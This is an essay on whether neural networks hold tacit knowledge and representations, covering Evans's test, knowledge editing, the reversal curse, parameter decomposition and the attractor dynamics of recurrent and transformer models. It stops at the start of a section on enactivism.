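Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, admits that the notion of tacit representation covers varied structures and is hard to define. These structures share a supposed link between a system's dispositions and something the system "inexplicitly" knows. The notion became more important with connectionism, because a trained network contains no list of rules.

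Grush summarises the main argument by comparing the tacit notion of representation with the receptor notion. On the receptor notion, a state is a representation because of what reliably causes it, whereas on the tacit notion it is one because of what it reliably causes. In the frog, the wiring from the bug detectors to the tongue would represent how to catch a bug because it reliably produces the strike.

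Ramsey then objects to both notions in much the same way. Dispositions are everywhere. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water and a rubber band to spring back, but nobody thinks that sugar represents how to dissolve. And saying only that a network is disposed to give correct answers seems to explain its answers just as well as saying that it tacitly represents the rules for finding them.

The regress argument does not answer this. It proves that a system needs some mechanisms that work without instructions, which Ramsey can accept. The regress stops at such a mechanism because nothing has to read it, and that is a reason to doubt that it is a representation. Spitzer's argument has a similar weakness because it relies on the claim that anything conveying information is a representation, which Ramsey disputes.

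### Evans's hundred sentences

A better reply starts from a puzzle about language. The equations of physics correctly describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist doesn't need to know them. Perhaps the rules of grammar describe English speakers in the same way. W. V. Quine, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, imagines boys at two Danish schools who learn English from different systems of grammar. The systems allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's behaviour, but each set guides only the boys who learned it. If speakers can't state the rules they follow, it is hard to see what could make it true that one set guides them and the other merely fits.

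The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, which Wright sets out and criticises in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. For example, the name *a* refers to John, and the predicate *F* means "is bald". Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences.

One theory of the language states the meaning of each sentence, which takes 100 statements. Another gives the meanings of the 20 words and a rule that a sentence is true if the thing named fits the predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker's ordinary behaviour cannot be evidence for one over the other.

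Evans suggested treating the theories as claims about causes. The first theory attributes 100 separate states to the speaker, one for each sentence. The second attributes 20 states, each of which helps explain the speaker's reaction to ten sentences. The table shows how a speaker who fits the first theory would differ from one who fits the second.

| | 100 separate states | 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
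| Sentences the speaker understands | 100 | 100 |
| Sentences a learner needs to meet | 100 | perhaps 19 |
| Sentences lost with one state | 1 | 10 |

The figure of 19 is only an illustration. A learner might hear *a* with all ten predicates, then *F* with the nine other names, and work out the remaining 81 sentences from their parts. Similarly, someone who forgets what *a* means after an injury should stop understanding all ten sentences containing *a* at once. Evans thought a full account of the brain would settle the matter, though evidence from learning and loss could already strongly support one side. On Wright's view, we would instead use that evidence to decide which account of the brain to accept.

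Experiments can therefore show whether the speaker tacitly knows the word meanings. But Evans gives up the contrast between knowledge and dispositions. For him, tacit knowledge is a disposition in the "full-blooded" sense of an underlying state that causes the behaviour. The experiments show how many such states there are and which behaviour depends on each.

Evans did not think these states were beliefs, because he thought a belief must be available for many different projects. A person who believes that something is poisonous can keep it away from their family, give it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance. We might casually say that a rat believes a food is poisonous after it has eaten the food and been sick, but this "belief" only makes the rat avoid the food. Tacit knowledge of what a word means is also available for only one project, which is understanding sentences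 that contain the word.

### From speakers to networks

Martin Davies extended the idea to neural networks in 1990. Budding (2025) explains Davies's three conditions in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. The network's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that are alike in meaning must share some property that determines how the network processes them. Most importantly, the network must be causally systematic, meaning that a single internal mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, handles all the cases that share a pattern of meaning. A network that has memorised the output for each input has no such mechanism.

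The toy review network has two weights, +1 for positive words and -1 for negative words. If we change the +1 to 0, h for "Great cast, lovely music, dull script" falls from 1 to -1 and the verdict becomes unfavourable. "Great" and "lovely" both stop counting, as would every other positive word, while "dull" works as before. Another network could produce the same outputs with a separate weight for each word in its vocabulary. Changing the weight for "great" in that network would not affect "lovely".

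Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail his test. In such networks, many units contribute to each pattern, and the pattern varies with context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" might produce no common pattern for "coffee", so nothing would guarantee that they engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that a common property isn't necessary. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and similar words get similar lists. Inputs with similar embeddings tend to receive similar processing even if they are not identical.

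There is a stronger reply for single words, because a transformer starts with the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs, apart from any adjustment for position, and mixes in the context afterwards. Davies's objection still applies to paraphrases that use different words. Closeness makes common processing more likely in those cases, but showing that it occurs requires an experiment inside the network.

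### Common causes without content

Wright raises a problem that would remain even if a network passed the test perfectly. The evidence from learning and loss supports a claim about causes, so we could keep the plain list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single physical state is involved in all ten sentences containing *a*. This accounts for the evidence just as well without attributing a meaning to the state. Evans needs a further reason to call the state knowledge of what *a* refers to.

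A keypad illustrates the difficulty. Many keypads have a wire for each row and a wire for each column, and pressing a key connects its row wire to its column wire. A keypad with ten rows and ten columns has 100 keys but only 20 wires, and cutting a row wire disables ten keys. Davies would rule out an ordinary keypad because its inputs and outputs needn't mean anything. But we could print one of Evans's sentences on each key and connect the wires to a display, so that each row wire lights up a name and each column wire lights up a predicate. The keypad then translates all 100 sentences, and the row wire for John is a causal common factor in translating the ten sentences about him.

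Few people would say the wire knows who *a* refers to. But this example is less clear-cut than the firing pin, because saying the wire stands for John helps explain why those ten keys, and no others, produce sentences about him. Ramsey would say the explanation works because somebody designed the display for people to read.

Wright also notices that Evans attributes only 20 states to the speaker, although the theory has 21 statements. No state corresponds to the rule for combining names with predicates, because the disposition for each word already covers how the speaker understands it in combination with a suitable name or predicate. Yet the theory cannot derive the meaning of any sentence without that rule. Even a speaker who passes Evans's test might therefore have no separate state that holds the rule, and the same could be true of a network that follows a rule.

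Wright himself proposes a looser connection between statements and states. To explain how pigeons find their way home, we could first write a program that would do the same, then find out how the bird's nervous system embodies it. The pigeon doesn't know the program's contents, and its states need not match them one to one. Wright grants that philosophers still have to clarify what it is for a system to "embody" information, so his proposal does little to answer Ramsey's question about function.

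### Does distributed storage leave room for beliefs?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon had drawn a more radical conclusion from the distributed storage of connectionist networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. Someone may have two reasons for going to the office, to read email and to talk to an assistant, yet go for only one of them. This makes sense only if one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it.

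To show that some networks have no separate part for each belief, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained one to label 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, so the second was not simply the first with something added. In each network, almost every weight contributed to almost every answer. No part could therefore be identified as the belief that dogs have fur, and it made no sense to ask whether that belief or another caused a given answer. Stich later restated the conclusion as a claim about certain sorts of connectionist models of belief, which the three of them took to conflict with our everyday conception of belief. If such a model correctly described human memory,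 there would be no beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

One reply is that everyday psychology assumes nothing about how a brain is organised. People explained each other's actions by beliefs long before they knew about neurons, and they would presumably continue to do so whatever neuroscientists found. This seems right about location, since everyday explanations don't depend on whether a belief occupies one spot or many. It is less convincing about causes, because if someone really went to the office for one reason and not the other, something about them must make that true.

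Another reply is that a network's beliefs are in its activations, where two networks with very different weights may still group their inputs in similar ways. But Ramsey and colleagues could respond that activations are temporary. A person still believes that dogs have fur while asleep or thinking about something else, so the activation pattern that "Dogs have fur" produces lasts too briefly to be the belief. The belief could instead be the network's standing disposition to produce that pattern. But this disposition depends on the weights, so the question is again whether it can change while the network's other dispositions stay the same.

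We can answer that sort of question with Evans's test. Even though every weight contributes to every answer, the stored facts may still be separable, because a change spread over many weights might remove one fact and leave the rest. Ramsey and colleagues looked for a difference between two trained networks, but deliberately changing one network and seeing which answers changed would have been a better test.

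### Editing a fact

Researchers have made many such changes to language models, mostly for the practical purpose of correcting them. The early work concentrated on feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention in a transformer. Geva and colleagues argued in 2021 that these layers work like a memory of keys and values:

output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + ...

Here x is the list of incoming activations, and the keys k and values v are lists of weights. The dot product x · k₁ is large when x resembles the first key. The function f sets negative results to zero, and the layer adds each value to its output in proportion to how well its key matched x. Budding reports that some keys responded to recognisable patterns, such as television series or ranges of time.

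This suggests where a common factor for one fact might be, although it is not explicit storage in Dennett's sense, since no part of the network contains a sentence that another part reads. Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for such a factor in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer produced the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The middle feed-forward layers mattered most. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the key for "Eiffel Tower", for example, would bring up a value associated with Rome instead of Paris.

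If one mechanism handles every question about where the tower is, the edit should change the answers to all of them without changing answers about other landmarks. In tests of many such edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For prompts about related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time after the edit, compared with 78.1% before. Budding treats the results as preliminary but compelling evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

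The editing results are weaker evidence than they look. Hase and colleagues replicated the work in 2023 and found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers picked out by the tracing method. Budding suggests that the network may store a fact redundantly or spread it over several layers. An edit could also make the model answer "Rome" by overriding the mechanism that produced "Paris", wherever that mechanism is, while leaving it intact. Evans's evidence came from loss, so a closer parallel would be to erase the connection with Paris and test whether the model then fails however the question is asked.

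Edits also spread less far than knowledge should. A model edited to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also answer that it is in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested consequences of this kind and found that editing methods often failed to change the related answers consistently. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the reported success depended on how researchers had tested for it. Many tests fed the model the correct answer word by word and stopped it at the correct length. When models had to answer without this help, editing succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row.

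This removes much of the support that high success rates seemed to give to the claim that the original facts have common factors. It does not prove the claim false, since a clumsy edit can fail on a well-organised network.

### Facts that work in one direction

The other half of Evans's evidence comes from learning. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The texts it learned from probably mention famous children far more often than their parents, so this alone proves little. The researchers therefore also trained a version of GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of a made-up work was a made-up person. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when a new prompt gave the description, but produced the right description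 only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

So the model had learned something that worked across different wordings, as a common factor would. But the mechanism that produced the name from the description did not produce the description from the name. On Evans's test, these are two pieces of tacit knowledge, and the model had acquired only one. A person who knows who composed a piece can normally name the composer when given the piece and the piece when given the composer, though people have one-way memories too, and most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards.

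The same models had little trouble when the fact was in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports that models reversed invented facts almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but nearly always failed when trained on them. The researchers also had models write out inferences from the facts and added these to the training data, which improved the results.

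A model can use a fact in its prompt for more projects, in Evans's phrase, than the same fact in its weights. In this respect the weights are closer to the rat's avoidance of bad food than to a belief about poison. This is the best support language models offer for Ramsey's preference for the word "disposition". But it applies only to how a particular kind of training stores isolated facts, and the improvement from better training data shows that weights can support recall in both directions.

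### Taking the weights apart

Editing starts from a fact the researcher has chosen, whereas parameter decomposition tries to find whatever separable mechanisms the weights contain. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component must be as simple as possible, and the network must need as few of them as possible for any one input.

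A made-up example with two weights shows why this matters for the argument of 1990. Suppose that the weights are 5 and 1, and that they are the sum of two components:

(5, 1) = (2, 3) + (3, -2)

Each component involves both weights, so neither weight belongs to a single mechanism. We can still remove the second component exactly by changing the weights to 2 and 3. The first demand alone doesn't identify the right components, because (4, 0) + (1, 1) also gives (5, 1). The other demands are meant to narrow the possibilities, based on which components the network can do without on a given input.

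One of the networks Braun and colleagues studied passed five input features through only two hidden units, so the features had to share weights. The method recovered five components, one for each feature. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a more robust version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It estimates how much each component matters for each input, then randomly removes those it estimates don't matter and checks that the output stays the same. This closely resembles Evans's evidence from loss, except that the researcher causes the damage.

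These demonstrations used small networks whose correct decomposition the researchers largely knew in advance, so they don't show how a large language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They do undermine the inference from "every weight takes part in everything" to "there are no separate states". They don't affect Ramsey's later argument, because each of the keypad's wires has a distinct and removable effect on what the keypad does, just as a component that handles one feature does in a network.

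## Dynamical explanation of recurrent networks

A network's weights determine how its activations change over time. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of such change, can describe this without first dividing the network into parts that store or stand for things. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed explaining minds this way. His model for the mind was a steam engine part that, he argued, does its job without representing anything.

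### The steam governor

A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed even though its load and steam pressure vary. James Watt solved this problem with a centrifugal governor, a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel and has two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from them partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

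Van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which would repeat a series of steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the valve adjustment that would change it by that amount.
4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

The computational governor would pass numbers from one step to the next, so it would seem to have input-output representations, which Ramsey accepts. Watt's governor has no such steps, and van Gelder described its arms with a single equation. If θ is their angle from the vertical and s is the speed of the spindle in radians per second, then

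acceleration of θ = s² cos θ sin θ - (g / l) sin θ - r × (velocity of θ)

The spinning throws the arms outwards (the first term), gravity g pulls them back down (the second, where l is the length of the arms), and friction r slows their movement (the third). At a constant speed s, the arms settle where the first two terms balance, at cos θ = g / (l s²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60° if the spindle turns once a second, and at about 66° if it turns 1.1 times a second. But the speed changes while the arms settle, because their angle controls the valve, which changes the speed.

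### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder gave four arguments against saying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. The philosopher William Bechtel answered them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that they rely on a representation without calling it that. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which can move the valve. To understand the governor, one has to learn how the angle registers the speed.

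Van Gelder also points out that correlation is not enough for representation, and that even the correlation is poor here because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, but thinks the angle counts as a representation because the valve also uses it. In his view, the lag only means that the angle represents the speed somewhat inaccurately, and representations can be inaccurate.

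The argument van Gelder considered deepest was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thought this relationship was too subtle and complex to be described as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a thing it also influences, which seems right. A driver who keeps a steady speed by watching the speedometer is part of a similar loop. The car's speed moves the needle, and the needle affects the speed through how hard the driver presses the pedal, but the needle still represents the speed.

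But nobody reads the governor's arms as a driver reads a speedometer. Bechtel's case depends on Watt's reason for adding the arms, and gunmakers have the same sort of reason for adding a firing pin. A trigger can't strike a cartridge directly, so the pin turns the trigger's movement into a blow. Bechtel admits that his notion of representation is very minimal and makes representations "fairly ubiquitous". He even finds them in fermentation, where the presence of a certain molecule carries the information that the cell needs more energy.

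Ramsey would treat this result as a reason to reject the notion. According to Grush, Ramsey goes through the main proposals for what counts as a representation in a dynamical model and argues that each is a version of a kind of representation he has already rejected. On his view, the governor's arms would only be causal mediators even if they had no effect on the engine's speed. He can therefore accept van Gelder's conclusion about the governor without relying on the argument from mutual influence.

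In a passage that Bechtel quotes, van Gelder and Robert Port allow that a dynamical system's states, its trajectories (the paths its state follows) and its attractors can all serve as representations. They distinguish dynamical models from computational ones by what their rules apply to. The rules of a dynamical model apply to numerical states, whereas those of a computational model apply to the representations themselves.

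This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a complete description of a neural network in terms of changing numbers would leave open whether any of those numbers represent something. Similarly, the laws of physics that govern the voltages in a pricing program include no terms for prices, yet on Ramsey's account some of those voltages represent numbers.

### Fixed points and eigenvalues

A recurrent network updates its hidden state h with each word it reads:

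h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t and F is the calculation that the weights carry out. F is usually too complicated to understand by inspecting the weights, so researchers study how it moves the hidden state:

1. **Find the fixed points.** These are states that F leaves almost unchanged when there is no input, so F(h) is close to h. Researchers start from many states that the network visits in normal use, and adjust each one until F hardly moves it.
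2. **Linearise.** Near a fixed point, a much simpler linear rule behaves almost like F, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost a straight line.
3. **Read the eigenvalues.** The linear rule has special directions in which each step simply multiplies a small disturbance by a fixed number, called an eigenvalue. If its size is below 1, the disturbance dies away. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows, and if it is exactly 1, the disturbance lasts.

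A recurrent version of the toy sentiment network needs only one unit:

h(t) = a h(t-1) + p(t) - n(t)

Now p(t) is 1 if the current word is positive and 0 otherwise, and n(t) is 1 if the current word is negative and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalue is a. The table shows how h changes over "Great cast, lovely music, dull script" for two values of a.

| Word | h if a = 1 | h if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 1 | 1 |
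| cast | 1 | 0.90 |
| lovely | 2 | 1.81 |
| music | 2 | 1.63 |
| dull | 1 | 0.47 |
| script | 1 | 0.42 |

With a = 1, the network keeps an exact tally. Neutral words leave h unchanged, so every value is a fixed point. With a = 0.9, the only fixed point is 0, and h moves towards it with each neutral word. After ten neutral words, only 35% of any value remains, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35. Word order also matters now. "Dull script, great cast, lovely music" contains the same words but leaves h at 1.04 instead of 0.42.

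A second unit turns the tally into a line attractor. Suppose this unit, g, rises by 1 at each comma and then halves at every step. If h = 2 and g = 1, over the next neutral words g falls to 0.5, 0.25 and so on, while h stays at 2. On a graph with h on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical, the state always moves back toward the line g = 0, but it can rest anywhere on that line. The eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.5 across it.

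Other update rules have separate fixed points. Take a single unit with the rule h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)), where tanh maps any number into the range from -1 to 1. Without input, its fixed points are about -0.96, 0 and 0.96. The eigenvalue at 0 is 2, so a state near 0 moves away from it. At the other two it is about 0.17, so nearby states quickly move towards them. The unit can therefore store one of two values. If it starts at -0.96, an input of 1 for a single step moves it only to -0.72, and it then returns to -0.96. An input of 3 for a single step moves it past 0 to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96.

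### Attractors in trained networks

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) applied this kind of analysis to networks that had learned their own solutions. One network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or -1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight of these were stable, one for each possible combination of the three bits.

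Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from almost every direction but repel it along one. To find out what the saddles did, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse that should flip one bit. The state came closer to a saddle each time until it crossed to the new resting point, much as the tanh unit has to cross 0. Nobody had designed the network to have eight attractors with saddles between them. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub, 2018) reports that an LSTM, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, also had eight stable fixed points when trained on this task.

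Attractors need not be exact. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required it to remember two numbers. It stored them in an approximate plane of states, where its state drifted too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds. Adding random noise to the weights made the drift worse but preserved the basic arrangement. Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and left open whether their method would work on harder ones.

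Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify sentiment in three collections of labelled reviews and sentences. The activity of single units looked hard to interpret. But in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state, and about 500 fixed points lay roughly along a line. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

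The eigenvalues explain how the LSTM remembered what it had read. The researchers converted each eigenvalue λ into a memory time of 1 / |ln |λ||, the number of words after which about 37% of an effect remains. The slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and the rest had less. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long. By the end of one, about 84% of the first word's effect along the slowest direction would remain, compared with 17% if the memory time were 100 words. The slowest direction also ran along the line of fixed points, as it should in a line attractor.

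Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The LSTM had apparently learned something very close to the toy network when *a* is just below 1. The four kinds of network behaved similarly, except that a simple recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation.

The line does not explain everything these networks do. A linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors built up over a review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. Counting also can't explain how a network handles "not bad". A classifier that ignored word order scored 93.37% on the Yelp reviews, while the best recurrent network scored 95.84%, so that network probably used some information about order. On the IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier scored higher than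 all four networks.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a possible mechanism in an invented task, where "not" reversed the sentiment of words in the next four steps and "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of only the next word. The trained network again had a line attractor with an eigenvalue very close to 1, along with directions in which the effects of "not" and "extremely" faded quickly. It could therefore keep a long-lasting tally of sentiment while briefly storing how to modify the words that followed.

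The shape of the attractor depends on what the network has to keep track of. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line generalises to a triangle when a network sorts texts into three categories and to a tetrahedron when there are four, because the network has to weigh the evidence for each category against the others. Maheswaranathan and Williams found in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* that the exact geometry of the activity can vary greatly between kinds of network, while the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them often stay the same. So two networks can solve a task in the same way even if their activation patterns look different.

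### Shared attractors and separate tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) tested whether a network needs a new set of attractors for each task it performs. They used networks that learned 15 related tasks. In one task, the network received a direction, waited, and then had to respond in that direction, while in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

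The networks stored directions in a ring attractor, a closed loop of resting states in which each position corresponds to a direction. During the delay, the ring lay at right angles to the output weights, so the stored direction did not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring tilted and the stored direction began to control the response.

To find out whether two tasks shared an attractor, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task signal from one task to the other and followed the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly and none disappeared, the researchers counted the attractor as shared. Several tasks shared a ring-shaped attractor, and two tasks that only required remembering a category shared a pair of separate fixed points. But an immediate response in the given direction and a delayed response in the opposite direction relied on different fixed points.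 The researchers acknowledge that another way of changing the signal might have revealed a connection between these.

They also found that silencing a group of units that helped to tilt the ring damaged only the tasks with delayed responses. By Evans's test, this is evidence of a common cause. Networks almost ten times larger also shared attractors, so the sharing was not merely a way to save space.

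These attractors did not always correspond to separate groups of units. Different computations tended to use different groups of units in networks whose units could take only positive values. When units could also take negative values, the division between computations remained but did not line up with the units, so a researcher who looked only for specialised units could easily miss it. The networks have since become a standard test case, and *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* uses them to evaluate models that infer dynamics from neural activity.

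### From recurrent networks to current language models

The method carries over fairly naturally to state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that some language models use. Their basic update resembles the toy network's, often with a separate value of a for each of many units. In some versions, a depends on the current word, so the word can affect how much of the earlier state the network keeps. The values of a help explain how long a unit retains something, but not what it retains.

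Most language models are transformers, which are harder to analyse in this way. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of path through a transformer. A horizontal path follows the state at one layer as the model generates successive tokens. A vertical path follows the state for a single token from layer to layer. Each layer has its own weights, so on a vertical path F changes at every step. A fixed point of one layer may not be a fixed point of the next, and an eigenvalue from one layer does not show how long an effect will last.

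Looped transformers are closer to recurrent networks because they run the same layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point and measured how far earlier states were from it. One model, Ouro, did not reach a fixed point even though each loop eventually changed its state very little, so small changes alone are weak evidence that a model has reached one.

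Ordinary transformers may not settle either. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that their states oscillate during reasoning instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, across subjects and model sizes. It suggests that the alternation between attention and feed-forward layers may cause this. If so, the oscillation results from the architecture and reveals little about any particular task.

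Researchers can still use the movement between layers to compare texts. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits one linear rule to the layer-to-layer changes for each topic and uses the rule's main directions as a fingerprint of the topic. A linear rule is reasonable because earlier studies found that neighbouring layers are related almost linearly. But *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the motion of a model's state is not enough to determine which computation the model is carrying out.

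*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes that as a transformer generates text, its state can fall into a "correct" basin or a "hallucinated" one, a basin being the set of states from which a system moves towards a particular attractor. It argues that the hallucinated basin is wide and hard to leave. Disturbing a correct run at a single step made it hallucinate in 87.5% of cases. In tests at one layer, attempts to correct a hallucinated run succeeded at most 29.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 10.4%, while attempts to corrupt a correct run succeeded 58% to 67% of the time.

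The asymmetry fits the proposal, but it doesn't establish that the basins exist. There are usually many more wrong answers than right ones, so damage to a model's state might lead to errors more easily than to corrections even without attractors. Finding the attractors, or showing that disturbed runs return to them, would be stronger evidence. The labels also depend on more than the model's dynamics, since calling a basin "hallucinated" requires comparing the model's answers with the facts.

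### Replacing representations or explaining them

The line attractor in a sentiment network seems to explain the network's output without reference to sentiment. Words move the network's state along a line, the state stays roughly where they leave it, and the output depends on its final position. An anti-representationalist could say that this is the whole explanation and that "sentiment" is only a convenient name for the line.

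But the explanation relies on sentiment even before anyone names the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues sorted words into positive, negative and neutral with a classifier trained on the sentiment labels. Without a grouping like this, they could report that "amazing" moves the state one way and "horrible" the other, but they could not explain what the words on each side have in common. To explain why the network is usually right, they would also have to say that its final position matches the balance of opinion in the review, just as the delivery robot's success depends on the match between its stored numbers and the roads.

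Bechtel describes an earlier example of the same combination. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in a sentence. For "boys who Mary chases feed cats", it correctly predicted a plural main verb, although the singular "Mary" comes between "boys" and that verb. The information was spread over too many units to study individually, so Elman looked for the main directions in which the hidden state varied. He then identified the directions along which the state differed between sentences such as "boys hear boy" and "boy hears boys". Elman used a dynamical analysis, but his explanation was that the hidden state represents aspects of the sentence.

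These analyses do replace representational explanations that assign a content to each separate unit or step of a network. A researcher who wants to know how the LSTM stores its tally should look at the position of the whole state along the line rather than at a single unit. If anything represents the tally, it is that position.

There is some reason to accept the network's position after each word as a representation on Ramsey's own terms. Ramsey counts the running total in a repeated addition as a representation, and the network's position has a similar role in adding up the balance of positive and negative words.

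But many things add up their inputs without representing the total. A bath with the plug in is a line attractor. If someone pours in a jug of water, the sloshing dies away and the water stays at its new level, whatever that is. The level depends on how much water has gone in, but we don't need to say that it represents that amount. So finding a line attractor in a network isn't enough to show that the network represents anything. It would help to find that later stages exploit relations between positions on the line, as Mallory requires of structural representation, or that the network corrects its position when later text shows that the position was wrong.

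The dynamics do not settle what h represents either. With a = 0.9, h at the end of "Great cast, lovely music, dull script" is lower than the true balance of positive and negative words. We could say that h misrepresents this balance because the network forgets, or that h correctly represents a different quantity, in which recent words count for more. The same equation, with an eigenvalue of 0.9, fits both interpretations.

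### Two views of the brain

Neuroscientists disagree over whether explanations should start from individual neurons or from whole populations. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer describe both positions. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by the signals that specific neurons process and pass to one another through their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains cognition by movement within spaces of population activity, or by transformations between such spaces, and treats the details of particular neurons as secondary.

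In the toy network, a Sherringtonian explanation would trace the effect of "great" through a weight of +1 to h and then through a weight of 2 to the output. Explaining the LSTM's behavior by its line attractor is Hopfieldian, since thousands of different connections could produce the same line. Barack and Krakauer think the Hopfieldian view explains cognition better, but it does not support anti-representationalism, because they take the spaces in which the activity moves to be representational. Krakauer has since joined Ramsey in asking for stronger evidence before researchers call neural states representations.

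A population model might also be only a compact description of what the neurons do. Bechtel raises a related issue about dynamical models in psychology. Some of them, such as Townsend and Busemeyer's model of decision making, relate quantities like the value a person attaches to an outcome, but these quantities are not interacting parts of a mechanism. Such a model can predict what would happen if a value changed, but it doesn't specify how the brain produces the result. Bechtel considers this a legitimate kind of explanation and thinks a mechanistic one can complement it.

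*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that population models in neuroscience give causal explanations as well as descriptions. It relies on Woodward's account of causation, under which a variable can be a cause even if it does not belong to a single neuron. This matters because many cortical neurons respond to a mixture of things, so researchers often can't match each part of a computation to its own group of cells.

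According to the abstract, researchers can change a population-level variable independently and observe the effect on the computation, which answers the objection that only the individual neurons are causes. The same population variables also appear in different animals and remain stable when the contributing neurons change. A good causal explanation should cite what makes a difference to the outcome, and which individual neurons are involved often makes no difference.

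This part of the argument is convincing, and neural networks are especially well suited to testing it. A researcher could move an LSTM's state along its line by changing its units in many different ways. If the verdict depended only on the resulting position, the position would explain the verdict better than a list of the units involved.

The abstract also concludes that the population variables are genuine representations, because changing their particular content changes the output to match. This does not follow from the causal argument. If someone lifted the arms of Watt's governor by hand, the valve would close as though the engine had sped up. The intervention changes the supposed content from "slow" to "fast", and the output changes to match, but that would also happen if the arms were only a causal mediator.

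## Enactivism: cognition without content

Van Gelder argues that Watt's governor keeps an engine's speed steady without representing it. Enactivists think much of what living things do is similar. They explain cognition by an organism's skilled interaction with its surroundings, and give internal representations a small role or none. The best-known early statement of enactivism is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch defined cognition as embodied action.

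### What enactivists deny

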